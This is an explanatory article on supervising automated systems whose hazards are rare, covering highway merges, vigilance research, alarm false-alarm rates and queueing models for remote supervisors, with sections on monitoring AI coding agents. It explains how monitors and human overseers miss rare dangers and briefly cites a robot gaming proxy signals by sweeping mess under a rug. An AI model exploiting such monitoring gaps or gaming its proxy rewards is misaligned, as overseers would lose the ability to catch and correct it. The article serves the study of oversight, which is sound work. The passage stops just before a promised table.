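# Human oversight of long routine operation with rare hazards

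## What makes rare hazards in long routine operation hard to oversee?

An automated car cruises along a highway for twenty minutes, then takes five seconds to merge with traffic from another road. It needs no human help while cruising but sometimes needs it during the merge, because another car may reach the merge point at the same moment. The merge is about 0.4% of the trip, and on most trips it is safe because no other car is close. A person could prevent the occasional bad merge, but only by paying attention at the right time, and nobody can tell twenty minutes ahead whether a merge will be dangerous.

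Many automated systems run for long stretches of *routine operation*, in which they need no human help, with an occasional *hazard*, a moment when the system may cause serious harm unless somebody acts. The *supervisor* is the person who watches the system or responds to its alerts, and who can make an *intervention* by blocking an action, correcting it or taking over. The system runs for far more hours than a supervisor can pay attention to, and nearly all of those hours contain no hazards.

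How rare the hazards are depends on what counts as a hazard. In May 2023, MIT News' *Exploring new methods for increasing safety and reliability of autonomous vehicles* put the rate of fatal crashes in American driving at one per hundred million miles. At 60 miles an hour, someone watching one car day and night would wait about 190 years for such a crash. Fatal crashes are an extreme case, since near misses and minor collisions are far more common. Hazards appear to be less rare for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks through actions such as running code or sending messages. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers a sample of 998,481 individual actions by agents built on the company's Claude models, of which 0.8%, roughly 8,000, appeared irreversible. Claude classified the actions, and an email to a customer counted as irreversible, so the share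 that could do serious harm is probably much smaller.

### Watching, answering calls, reading the record

The simplest arrangement is for the supervisor to watch everything as it happens, as a driver using lane-keeping is supposed to watch the road. This way, no hazard is missed because the machine failed to alert the supervisor. But each machine needs one person's full attention, and that person gets worse at detecting the rare event as the hours pass.

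Alternatively, the supervisor does something else until an automatic detector alerts them. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, described this "alerted-monitor" role on airliner flight decks, in automated factories and in power plant control rooms. The remote help for cars that MIT News described works the same way, with the car cruising on its own and handing control to a remote person for a merge. At highway speeds this was still hypothetical in 2023. Hickert, Li and Wu (2021), in *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic*, allowed a human five to eight seconds to take over a vehicle safely. If a merge lasts five seconds, the detector must therefore predict danger and alert the person before the merge begins.

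The supervisor can also read the record afterwards. This gives them time to think and a chance to correct the system before its next run, but any harm in the record has already happened. In March 2026 SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI had used an automatic monitor to check tens of millions of records of coding agents working inside the company over five months. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, which went to staff for review, and none set off the highest level. That is at most about one alert per ten thousand records, and many of the alerts came from staff deliberately provoking the behaviour as a test. OpenAI suggested that faster monitoring might eventually allow checks before an action instead of after it. The supervisor would then be on call instead of reading records afterwards.

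People shift between these arrangements as they get used to a system. Among users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, newcomers let every action through without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Yet the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. The product asks for manual approval by default, so part of the change may just be that users take time to change the setting.

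Researchers define "oversight" differently. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, reserve "control" for what people do before or during operation and "oversight" for governance and for review after the event. They class a human waiting for an anomaly alarm as passive oversight, which still needs some means of control once the alarm sounds. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, use "human oversight" for all of these and divide it into layers by timescale. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient works in real time, while a designer who watches for drift over many patients and retrains the system works on a longer cycle. The broad usage is more useful for comparing arrangements because most real systems combine several.

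### Two meanings of "scalable oversight"

AI researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for the general problem of supervising AI systems well when humans have too little time, or too little ability to judge the work, to check everything. This definition combines two limits that come from different papers, and much of the literature doesn't distinguish between them.

The first difficulty researchers described was a shortage of time. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues imagined a robot that cleans an office. Its designers want it to earn something like a high score from a user who has spent a few hours inspecting the result, but no user will do that for every training example. The robot therefore learns from signals that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. It can do well on these and still fail at the real aim, for example by sweeping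 the mess under a rug or throwing out a stray phone along with the candy wrappers. They asked how to use a "limited oversight budget" well. One proposal was a form of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) in which the agent sees its true reward on only a small fraction of steps and, in the most interesting version, may choose which steps to ask about. The problem arises even if the user judges well, because there are too many cleanings to inspect in the time available.

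Their problem concerned training, where the robot loses a bit of information if its trainer skips a step. But in live operation, a supervisor who skips the wrong five seconds of a car's trip may let a crash happen.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, defined scalable oversight by a shortage of human ability rather than time, as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills the task needs. A human with unlimited hours could still be wrong. To study this before such systems existed, they gave people questions that were too hard for them and an unreliable AI assistant to consult. The people with the assistant beat the assistant alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. The two shortages are closely related, and in one of the two tasks the experimenters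 created a lack of ability by limiting time. That task asked about short stories of some 5,000 words, which an educated adult can follow in 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had only five.

Later authors often keep the 2016 citation but describe the problem differently. *The Oversight Game* (2025) and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) both credit Amodei and colleagues with the question of how to supervise systems whose capabilities may exceed the evaluator's. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) stays closer to the original by referring to "limited resources and bandwidth", and the survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists both the cost of frequent human evaluation and the difficulty of judging complex behaviour. More supervisors or better-timed calls to them help when time is short, but not when supervisors cannot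 tell good work from bad.

The first difficulty in overseeing rare hazards is a shortage of time. Driving isolates this difficulty unusually well, since an ordinary competent driver can recognise a dangerous merge. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the volume of AI-written code could also overwhelm human reviewers, long before the code becomes too hard for experts to understand. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. Bodkin and colleagues knew of no literature on extending human oversight to such volumes of AI output, but traffic engineers have worked on a closely related problem for some years.

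### From hazard to intervention

Suppose that a supervisor answers calls and that a *gate*, meaning a rule or a model, decides when to call. For the supervisor to catch a hazard, the gate must flag it, somebody must be free to take the call, and that person must see what is wrong and act before it is too late. The chance of success is a product:

$$P(\text{caught}) = P(\text{flagged}) \times P(\text{free} \mid \text{flagged}) \times P(\text{acts in time} \mid \text{called})$$

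All three probabilities are for moments that are hazardous, and the vertical bar means "given that". Suppose a gate flags 99% of hazards, there are enough staff that someone is free to take 99.9% of those calls, and supervisors recognise the danger and act in time on 70% of the calls they take. The product is 0.99 × 0.999 × 0.7, or about 0.69. Of every hundred hazards, the gate misses one, about a tenth of one is flagged when nobody is free, and supervisors take the call but fail to recognise the danger or act in time on nearly thirty.

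A perfect gate would raise the total from 0.69 to 0.70. Eliminating every staffing shortfall would not change the second decimal. If supervisors handled 80% of their calls correctly instead of 70%, the total would rise to 0.79. A product of probabilities can never exceed its smallest factor, so a high figure for one link does not show that the whole system is reliable. For instance, the "reliability" that Hickert and colleagues calculate for merging cars is the share of calls that find a supervisor free, and they state that the final safety of the system still depends on human fallibility.

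Gaube and colleagues, drawing on psychology and law, break the problem down in a similar way. In their account, success at catching an AI system's errors depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is of identifying them, and how well the available interventions work. The last condition matters because an overseer who "acts in time" must have something effective to do. A remote supervisor who sees a collision coming on video has not caught it if the steering connection is dead, because they cannot steer the vehicle away.

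The formula holds exactly as long as the call is the only route to rescue, but an engineer cannot change one of its factors without affecting others. A more sensitive gate flags more hazards but also raises more false alarms. These make it less likely that a supervisor is free, and they change what a typical call looks like to the person who answers it. Hazards may also arrive together, as when a sudden storm affects every car in a city, and then supervisors are busiest when the calls are real.

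### What rarity does to a good gate

Suppose that 100 of a million moments in a system's operation are hazardous, and that a gate catches 99% of the hazards and gives a false alarm on 1% of the harmless moments. The gate flags 99 of the 100 hazards and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless moments. The supervisor therefore receives 10,098 moments, only 99 of which are hazardous.

This is a large gain over having no gate. A supervisor who reviewed a random 1% of the moments would look at about as many, 10,000, but would expect to find only one hazard, and more than a third of such samples would contain none. Compared with watching everything, the gate cuts the viewing about a hundredfold and misses one hazard. Still, the *prevalence*, the share of the moments shown to the supervisor that contain a hazard, has only risen from 0.01% to about 1%. If each call takes half a minute, the supervisors spend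 84 hours on calls, including about 50 minutes on real hazards.

Better detection hardly changes this. A gate that caught all 100 hazards would still show the supervisor a prevalence of 1%. The false-alarm rate governs the result, as the following figures show for a gate that always catches 99%:

| False-alarm rate | Moments sent to the supervisor | Real hazards among them | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
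| 1% | 10,098 | 99 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1,099 | 99 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 199 | 99 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 109 | 99 | 91% |

The lower rows flatter the gate, because a stricter threshold normally costs some detection too.

Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) pointed out in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that because collisions are so rare, even a sensitive warning system with few false alarms per mile will mostly sound when no collision is coming. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) applied the same reasoning to computer security. He imagined a site that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from break-ins. Even a detector that caught every break-in would need a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 for just two thirds of its alarms to be genuine, and he doubted that real detectors could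 achieve that rate. If a detector raised 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, he expected everyone to stop caring when it went off.

Whether a gate helps then depends on the person who responds to it. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), a human-factors paper, credits Sorkin and Woods with showing that a human and an alarm together may do better than the human alone only when false alarms are relatively few. When there are too many, the operator begins to ignore the alarm. Axelsson believed, but had not measured, that a security officer would learn to ignore alarms even with time to investigate every one. The worked example assumes a 70% chance that the supervisor acts in time, and this has to hold when only about one call in 102 is a real hazard.

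## Why do people miss rare dangers?

A supervisor can miss a hazard because they have been watching for too long, or because hazards are so rare that they have come to expect none. Psychologists call the fall in detection over a long watch the *vigilance decrement*, and the rise in misses when targets are rare the *low prevalence effect*. People often confuse the two because jobs that require hours of watching usually have rare targets as well. But the remedies can differ. Rest helps a radar operator who is tired, but may not help one who is alert and has learned that almost every blip is harmless.

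### Time on watch

In 1943 the British air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. He imitated their work with a clock hand that moved in regular steps over a blank background and occasionally made a double jump, which observers had to report. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes how detection fell steeply in the first 30 minutes of a two-hour watch and more slowly after that. Later experiments found the same early drop, but it is a group average that few individuals follow closely. If a rota relieves everyone after half an hour, the relief will therefore come too late for some people and too early for others.

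Psychologists have two main explanations for the decline. According to the depletion theory, holding attention on a sparse display is hard work that uses up a limited mental resource faster than the observer can replenish it. In support of this, some experiments found a larger decline when the task was more demanding or the observers were short of sleep. According to the mind-wandering theory, the work is too dull to hold attention, which drifts to the observer's own thoughts. Some experiments support this theory too, because people did worse on an undemanding task than on two tasks at once and reported more stray thoughts as time went on.

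The theories lead to conflicting advice, since a tired observer needs less to do and a bored one needs more. Hemmerich and colleagues describe several attempts to combine them. In one, the amount of attention stays constant, but the observer gradually loses control over where it goes. In another, the observer keeps weighing the task against something more rewarding, not necessarily consciously. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, conclude that no single theory accounts for all the evidence. They also point to recent studies in which greater motivation and interest reduced the decline, which is hard to explain if a resource simply runs out.

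### Separating rarity from time

To separate the effect of time from the effect of rarity, an experimenter has to keep the task and its duration the same and change only how often the event occurs. Karimi-Rouzbahani, Woolgar and Rich (2021) did this in *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur*. Participants watched dots move along marked paths towards an object in the middle of a screen. Each dot was supposed to turn aside before it reached the object, and participants pressed a button to deflect any that didn't. They did this for about half an hour with 50% of the relevant dots failing to turn, and for another half hour with 6% failing.

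In the first 110 seconds, participants missed 29% of the frequent failures and 40% of the rare ones. The miss rate for frequent failures then fell and levelled off at about 17%, while the rate for rare failures rose steadily to 76% in the last block. The 76% figure is rough because each person saw only two rare failures per block, but the two conditions clearly diverged from the fourth block onwards. Over the half-hour task, performance declined only when people rarely had to act, which is the usual situation of someone who supervises a reliable machine.

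### A stricter standard for saying yes

The low prevalence effect has a different explanation, from signal detection theory. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) dates the theory's use in research on watchkeeping to the early 1960s. Suppose every glimpse of a road gives the supervisor some amount of evidence for danger. Hazards usually give more evidence than harmless scenes, but the two overlap, so the supervisor needs a cut-off, called the *criterion*, above which they will say "hazard". A hazard above the criterion is a hit, a hazard below it is a miss, and a harmless scene above it is a false alarm. A supervisor who raises the criterion gives fewer false alarms but misses more hazards, even though their eyesight and attention haven't changed.

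Psychologists calculate the criterion, *c*, and the ability to tell hazards from harmless scenes, *d′* ("d-prime"), from the hit rate *H* and the false-alarm rate *F*:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

Here *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A *c* of zero means the observer leans towards neither answer, and a positive *c* means they lean towards "no hazard". The miss rate alone cannot show whether someone fails to see hazards or demands too much evidence before reporting them, but the false-alarm rate helps to distinguish the two. If misses rise and false alarms fall, the observer has probably started to require more evidence.

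### The dashcam experiments

Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, tested whether rarity has this effect on drivers. Sixteen licensed drivers aged 20 to 35 watched clips from real dashboard cameras online, each a third of a second long. The hazards included braking cars, pedestrians and animals, and the clips containing them stopped just before the driver who was filming began to react. After each clip, participants pressed one key for "hazard" or another for "no hazard", and the screen told them whether they were right. They completed two sessions on different days. In one session, half of the 440 clips contained a hazard, and in the other, only 20 of 500 did (4%).

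Participants missed 18.2% of the hazards when hazards were common and 39.7% when they were rare. Their false-alarm rate fell from 8.6% to 1.4%. The criterion rose from 0.24 to 0.99, while *d′* did not change significantly (2.31 and 2.53). Time on watch cannot explain the difference, because both sessions lasted about half an hour and offered a break every 60 trials.

This shift is understandable because it reduces total errors, even though it doubles the number of missed hazards. With the error rates of the 50% session, a participant in the 4% session would have made about 4 misses and 41 false alarms, or about 45 errors in total. At the actual rates, a participant made about 8 misses and 7 false alarms, or about 15 errors.

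Whether that is a good trade depends on what each kind of error costs. If *p* is the prevalence, and the two distributions of evidence are normal curves of equal width, the criterion with the lowest expected cost is

$$c^{*} = \frac{1}{d'} \ln\!\left( \frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a miss}} \right)$$

At 4% prevalence, harmless clips outnumber hazards by 24 to 1. If both errors are equally bad, *c** is about 1.26, so participants were if anything a little too willing to report a hazard. If a miss is 24 times as bad as a false alarm, *c** falls to zero and the observer should not lean towards "no hazard". A crash is far worse than 24 needless taps on the brake. But people adjust much more readily to how often hazards occur than to how much they matter. Kosovicheva and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which payoffs moved the criterion less than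 prevalence did.

They then ran four variations with new participants:

| Variation | Misses when hazards were more common | Misses when hazards were rarer |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback after every clip (the original experiment) | 18.2% (half of clips) | 39.7% (4% of clips) |
| No feedback after clips | 23.6% (half) | 26.6% (4%) |
| Feedback only after a missed hazard | 16.1% (half) | 25.6% (4%) |
| Participants could correct their answer | 18.0% (half) | 34.1% (4%) |
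| Rarer hazards, with half the participants briefed | 36.6% (10% of clips) | 56.9% (1% of clips) |

Participants could correct their answers, which tested whether they were pressing "no hazard" out of habit and noticing too late. Some may have been, but most of the effect remained. In the last experiment, hazards appeared in 1% of clips, and participants missed more than half of them. Half of the 32 participants first read a warning that people often miss rare events, along with the slogan "if you don't find it often, you often don't find it". The warning made no significant difference. With only five hazards per person in the 1% session, the experiment could have failed to detect a modest benefit, but it does rule out a warning like this as a complete cure.

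Feedback made the largest difference. Without it, the gap between common and rare hazards shrank to three percentage points and was not statistically significant. Kosovicheva and colleagues suggest that feedback teaches people how rare the hazards are, as an earlier experiment with coloured patches had found. Drivers probably learn the same thing each time they brake and then see that they didn't need to. A supervisor who answers alarms would learn it from each alarm that turns out to be harmless.

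The participants watched brief video clips at home, without steering a car or risking a crash. Real driving provides more context and has much higher stakes, which might reduce misses. However, even a 1% hazard rate is far above the rate of near-collisions on the road, and misses rose each time the experimenters made hazards rarer. The exact percentages are not a reliable guide to miss rates in a control room. The direction of the effect is more certain, because 54 of the 64 people who received full feedback missed a larger share of the hazards when these were rarer.

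### Are very dangerous hazards spared?

In *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, Song and Wolfe (2024) tested whether people miss rare hazards only when they are minor, such as a paper bag on the road, or also when they are serious, such as a charging moose. They combined the dashcam results with ratings from 48 other drivers, who had scored every clip from 0 (very safe) to 1 (very hazardous), and divided the hazards into four equal groups by median rating. The table shows the difference in miss rate between the 4% and 50% sessions for two of the experiments.

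| Hazards by rated danger | Extra misses with feedback, in percentage points | Extra misses when participants could also correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Least dangerous quarter | 32 | 37 |
| Second quarter | 20 | 26 |
| Third quarter | 21 | 18 |
| Most dangerous quarter | 12 | 6 |

People missed dangerous hazards less often than milder ones, and rarity added fewer misses for the dangerous ones. But they still missed the most dangerous hazards at least twice as often at 4% prevalence as at 50%. The evidence for this comes mainly from the original experiment. When participants could correct themselves, the remaining six-point difference was not statistically significant, so some of the misses on the most dangerous hazards were probably slips of the finger. Song and Wolfe point out that such slips still matter on the road, where a driver who hits the accelerator instead of the brake may have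 no time to correct the mistake.

The reanalysis also qualifies the result about feedback. Song and Wolfe estimated how dangerous a clip had to be for participants to call it a hazard half the time. When hazards became rare, this threshold rose by 0.30 on the 0-to-1 scale with feedback and by 0.13 without it. Removing feedback therefore seems to weaken the effect considerably but not eliminate it.

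### Supervising a car that mostly drives itself

Partly automated cars combine long watches with rare hazards. The car controls its speed, its steering or both, and the driver has to notice when it fails. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021) reviewed 20 papers on drivers who supervised such cars with no other task to distract them. In one simulator experiment, a parked van suddenly pulled out in front of the car, and drivers reacted more slowly if they had been supervising the automation than if they had been driving. In another experiment, on a real highway, drivers pressed a button whenever they felt a small motor vibrate. They were slower with the automation on, and slower still in the second half of the drive. In a third, drivers responded faster when the car automated only speed or only steering than when it automated both.

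Not all of the studies agree. One gave 30 drivers two emergencies each and found no significant difference between automated and manual driving. Two others asked people to look out for particular billboards or red cars and found no significant slowing over the drive. The method may partly explain these results. Staging one emergency per driver produces very little data, but staging many keeps the driver alert and removes the boredom being studied. The longest drive in the review lasted an hour, so these experiments also provide little evidence about a full working day.

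Other experiments have examined where drivers direct their attention. In a study by Morando and colleagues, drivers looked at the road 76% of the time when driving manually and 64% of the time with the automation on. *On investigating drivers’ attention allocation during partially-automated driving* (Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi, 2024) tested whether drivers take in what they see when they look elsewhere. Twenty-seven volunteers each made two ten-minute drives in a simulator, one manual and one automated, past billboards with famous logos. They were more likely to look at the billboards during the automated drive, and more likely to recognise those billboards in a surprise memory test afterwards. At least over ten-minute drives, automation seems to have left the drivers with spare attention, some of which went to the billboards.

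Rarity makes people stricter about what they report as a danger, but it is less clear whether a long watch does the same or makes them worse at seeing danger. Jalal Eddine and colleagues describe an experiment by Greenlee and colleagues in which drivers had to report vehicles that had stopped in a dangerous position and ignore those that had stopped safely. Over time, drivers of the automated car gave more false alarms and became worse at telling the two apart, while manual drivers did not change. A stricter criterion would have produced fewer false alarms, so this looks like a loss of sensitivity. Yet Lupiáñez and colleagues cite a 2026 study by McCarley and colleagues that attributes the vigilance decrement to changes in bias, guessing and momentary lapses, with no loss of sensitivity. The disagreement matters for design because a lower threshold for reporting could offset a stricter criterion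 but would not help a driver who can no longer tell a dangerous car from a safe one.

### Warnings at the wrong time, and warnings about nothing

An alarm might avoid both problems by signalling when to look. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (Song and Wolfe, 2026) tested how accurate such an alarm has to be. In the first experiment, 46 young drivers watched clips of one to five seconds, all of which contained a hazard, and pressed a key to show whether it was on the left or right. On some trials there were no beeps. On the others, three quick beeps sounded 0.5 or 0.25 seconds before the hazard began, as it began, or 0.1 seconds after.

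Beeps at any of these times, even the late ones, made people faster. With the earliest beeps, people located the hazard an average of 77 milliseconds after it began, compared with 289 milliseconds when the beeps and the hazard coincided. Compared with no warning, the early beeps saved about 400 milliseconds, in which a car at 60 miles an hour travels about 11 metres, but accuracy fell by about three percentage points.

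In the second experiment, with 48 new participants, only half of the clips contained a hazard, and some of the beeps were false. For one group the beeps were right 80% of the time, and for the other they were right half the time, which made them useless as a guide. Neither group detected hazards faster or more accurately with the beeps than without. A Bayesian analysis favoured no benefit over a benefit by about 12 to 1 for speed and 19 to 1 for accuracy. The first group apparently ignored beeps that were far more reliable than an ordinary gate for rare hazards, which may be right about 1% of the time.

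False alarms may not be the whole reason. The second experiment also had fewer hazards than the first, and participants found about 93% of them, so the beeps could not have helped much. Drivers who are tired or distracted might benefit more. In earlier simulator studies with eight or fewer false alarms per session, drivers kept responding to the warnings, but here even the group with fewer false alarms heard 20. Song and Wolfe also cite studies of police crash records that found fewer crashes among cars with forward collision warnings, so imperfect alarms can evidently work on real roads. But making an alarm sound earlier to give people more time usually makes it less accurate, and these results suggest that people tolerate poor timing much better than false alarms.

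### How many vehicles can one person watch?

If watching one reliable car is too dull, watching several might keep a supervisor alert. Estimates of how many vehicles or robots one person can supervise have ranged from two to twelve, partly because researchers mixed watching with helping. Bogg and Birrell (2025), in *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, separated the two tasks in an experiment at Coventry University. Twenty-four participants watched simulated automated vehicles drive around a suburb modelled on Coventry, and handed any that seemed to need help to a remote operator. Each participant had four 15-minute trials, with three, five, seven and nine vehicles. Bogg and Birrell measured participants' performance, decisions, perceived workload and awareness of the situation.

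When one person monitored several self-driving vehicles, awareness was highest with five and monitoring was best with five to seven. With three, people tended to micromanage, and they called for help when the vehicle did not need it. The published abstract describes nine as manageable for short surges "without significant performance degradation", but Coventry University's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025) reports that performance with nine "dropped considerably". Both could be true, because a sizeable drop among 24 people may not be statistically significant. The university recommends five vehicles per person.

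That number applies to work in which hazards were not rare. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026), each vehicle presented a situation that might need help about once every ten minutes, so someone with five vehicles faced one roughly every two minutes. The vehicles also did much of the detecting. A coloured border showed each vehicle's own estimate of its risk, a timer showed how long it had been standing still, and a text message gave the reason. When a vehicle requested help, participants provided it 92% of the time, and when it didn't, they left it alone 94% of the time. The experiment measured how well people respond to vehicles' alerts more than how well they spot a danger that a vehicle has missed.

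These situations also did not require quick action, because the vehicle had already stopped and the situations lasted 51 seconds on average. Participants took 13 seconds to respond, which is fast enough for a delivery van stuck behind a queue. But a car on a highway travels about 350 metres in 13 seconds, and a five-second merge would be over before they responded.

Participants in Coventry lost nothing by intervening, and a stationary vehicle gave them a visible reason to worry. This may explain why they intervened needlessly, even if rarity makes people reluctant to say yes. The longer the vehicle stood still, the more likely they were to intervene (a correlation of 0.83). More than half of the needless interventions came while passengers were getting on or off. When Bogg and Birrell left out the amber border that normally appeared after ten seconds, participants intervened more often,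 both when the vehicle needed help and when it did not. The alert had apparently reassured them that the vehicle had detected the stop. This reassurance saves unnecessary work, but it also makes people less likely to step in when the vehicle is stuck.

### What helps

Breaks help people stay vigilant during a long watch. Hemmerich and colleagues report experiments in which rest periods restored vigilance fully or in part, and one in which people did better when they could set their own pace. Rewards helped only briefly. But none of these measures addresses rarity. The dashcam participants could rest every 60 trials and still missed hazards twice as often when the hazards were rare.

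Feedback can reduce the vigilance decrement but cause the low prevalence effect. Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026), in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, found that occasional reports on performance reduced the decline over time, by an amount that depended on cognitive ability. In the dashcam experiments, feedback after every clip produced most of the low prevalence effect. All participants in those experiments also saw their overall accuracy every 60 trials, and the group that received no feedback on single clips showed little effect. Periodic summaries may therefore be safer than feedback on every decision. Another option is to tell people only about the hazards they missed. Participants given this feedback missed 25.6% of the rare hazards, compared with 39.7% for those told about every answer, but in live operation somebody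 has to discover the misses first.

A manager can also make hazards less rare by planting artificial ones. In baggage-search experiments published in 2007, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that short retraining periods with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep a better threshold for reporting a target afterwards, when targets were rare and they received no feedback. Planting targets in the live stream would take more work, because raising the prevalence from 1% to 10% would mean adding ten artificial hazards to every hundred real calls. In the dashcam experiments, misses fell from 57% to 37% with the same change in prevalence. The benefit would probably disappear if supervisors learned to recognise the artificial hazards. The system would also have to stop supervisors' responses to these hazards from reaching a real car, where braking suddenly for an imaginary pedestrian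 could cause a crash.

Adding a second reader, who checks the same material, probably helps less than it would if the two readers' misses were unrelated. In that case, if each missed 40% of hazards, both would miss the same hazard only 16% of the time. But the dashcam participants tended to miss the same sort of clip, those that other drivers had rated less dangerous, and rarity would push both readers towards "no hazard". False alarms would nearly double if either reader could raise one, and so would the staff time required. The second reader must also see everything the first one saw, because someone who checks only the reported hazards cannot find those the first reader missed.

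Some researchers doubt that laboratory results like these tell us much about real work. The psychologist Peter Hancock, whose objection Hemmerich and colleagues discuss, calls the vigilance decrement "iatrogenic", or caused by the treatment, because he thinks performance declines when experimenters force people to watch something pointless. Hemmerich and colleagues answer that similar declines occur in realistic driving and in military surveillance, but they accept that motivation matters and cite a study of mammogram reading in which sensitivity did not fall with time. The effect of rarity may be harder to overcome than the decline over time. Kosovicheva and colleagues cite a different study of breast screening in which experts missed abnormalities when they were rare, despite the experts' training and the high stakes. Experienced and motivated readers can apparently maintain their sensitivity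 through a long session and still miss cancers because cancers are rare.

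## How many supervisors are needed if they step in only at dangerous moments?

The participants in Coventry watched their vehicles continuously and did best with about five each. If supervisors wait for calls instead, the number of vehicles each can handle depends on how often vehicles call and how long each call takes. Hickert, Li and Wu calculated this number for highway merges in a paper first posted in 2021 and published in *IEEE Transactions on Robotics* in 2023. In their scheme, a remote supervisor takes control shortly before a merge, and only if the merge could end in a collision.

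### Which merges need a person

The highway in the study is a single-lane ring that cars join from on-ramps. Because a ring has no ends, it can represent a long stretch of road with the same traffic everywhere. Some cars are automated and people drive the rest. An automated car coming down a ramp has to decide whether to call for help.

It does this with a *reachability* calculation, which finds every position a vehicle could get to within a given time. The furthest a car can travel is

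$$d = vt + \tfrac{1}{2}at^2$$

where *v* is its present speed, *a* is the hardest it can accelerate and *t* is the time allowed, called the horizon. The horizon is the five to eight seconds allowed for a person to take control. The car calls a supervisor only when two things are true at once: it could reach the merge point within the horizon, and so could a car already on the highway. If either car is too far away to get there, the two cannot collide at the merge point within that time.

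Suppose a highway car is travelling at 30 metres per second (67 miles an hour), a ramp car is travelling at 20, and both can accelerate by at most one metre per second every second. In five seconds the highway car can cover at most 162.5 metres and the ramp car 112.5. The ramp car therefore calls for help if it is within 112.5 metres of the merge point while the highway car is within 162.5. Most such merges would have gone well anyway. The highway car might be about to slow down, or it might pass the merge point long before the ramp car arrives. The ramp car still calls for help in these cases because the rule counts every collision that is physically possible.

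How often this happens depends on the traffic. Hickert, Li and Wu used the spacing of on-ramps on interstate highways in California and Washington to estimate that a car's reach covers about a tenth of the ring. From here on, *d* is measured as a fraction of the ring, so it is 0.1. If a car is equally likely to be anywhere, it has a 10% chance of being within reach of a given merge point. For several cars, they add up the individual chances, which gives an upper limit on the chance that at least one is within reach. This limit is always valid, but it is uninformative when it exceeds 1, as it does with the 16 cars in several of their illustrations, where the sum is 1.6.

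If the cars' positions are also independent of one another, the exact share of merges that need a supervisor is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%. In traffic this dense, the reachability rule lets supervisors skip only about one merge in five, and most of the saving comes from not watching the cars while they cruise. With only one other car on the ring, supervisors could skip nine merges in ten.

### When nobody is free

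Hickert, Li and Wu also made a rough estimate that leaves out reachability. A 15-mile highway trip at 50 miles an hour takes 18 minutes. If every trip includes one merge, and each merge occupies a supervisor for a minute, then one supervisor has enough time for 18 cars. Only about a third of American driving takes place on such highways, so the figure rises to about 52 cars when all driving is counted.

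This works only if each call arrives just as the last one ends, but real calls overlap. Two cars may need help in the same ten seconds, and then none may need it for the next minute. A car five seconds from a merge cannot wait for a supervisor the way a caller waits in a telephone call centre. If no supervisor is free, the car merges unsupervised, and nobody can step in if it is about to crash.

Telephone engineers had the same problem with lines, because a call was lost if every line was busy. The Danish engineer A. K. Erlang published a formula for the share of lost calls in 1917, and the textbook *Introduction to Queueing Theory and Stochastic Teletraffic Models* (2013) derives it. Let λ be the average number of calls per minute and μ the number that one supervisor can complete per minute. The *offered load*, *A* = λ/μ, is the average number of supervisors who would be busy with an unlimited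 team. Let π*ₙ* be the share of time that exactly *n* supervisors are busy.

Over a long period, the number of busy supervisors must rise from *n* to *n* + 1 as often as it falls back. It rises whenever a call arrives, at rate λ. It falls whenever one of the *n* + 1 busy supervisors finishes, at rate (*n* + 1)μ. Therefore

$$\lambda\,\pi_n = (n+1)\,\mu\,\pi_{n+1}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \pi_{n+1} = \frac{A}{n+1}\,\pi_n$$

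Applying this repeatedly from *n* = 0 gives π*ₙ* = π₀*Aⁿ*/*n*!. With *k* supervisors, the shares from π₀ to π*ₖ* must add up to 1, which fixes π₀. The share of time in which all *k* are busy is then

$$P_k = \frac{A^k/k!}{\sum_{i=0}^{k} A^i/i!}$$

If calls arrive independently of one another at a steady average rate, what engineers call a Poisson process, they are no more likely to arrive at busy times than at quiet ones. So *Pₖ* is also the share of calls that find nobody free. It is easiest to calculate one supervisor at a time, starting from *P*₀ = 1 (with no supervisors, every call is lost):

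$$P_k = \frac{A\,P_{k-1}}{k + A\,P_{k-1}}$$

Take a region with ten calls a minute, each of which occupies a supervisor for 30 seconds. Hickert, Li and Wu put the time per merge at 15 to 60 seconds, including the time to understand the situation and take control. The offered load is 10 × 0.5 = 5, so five supervisors would have just enough hours in the day. This is how they would do:

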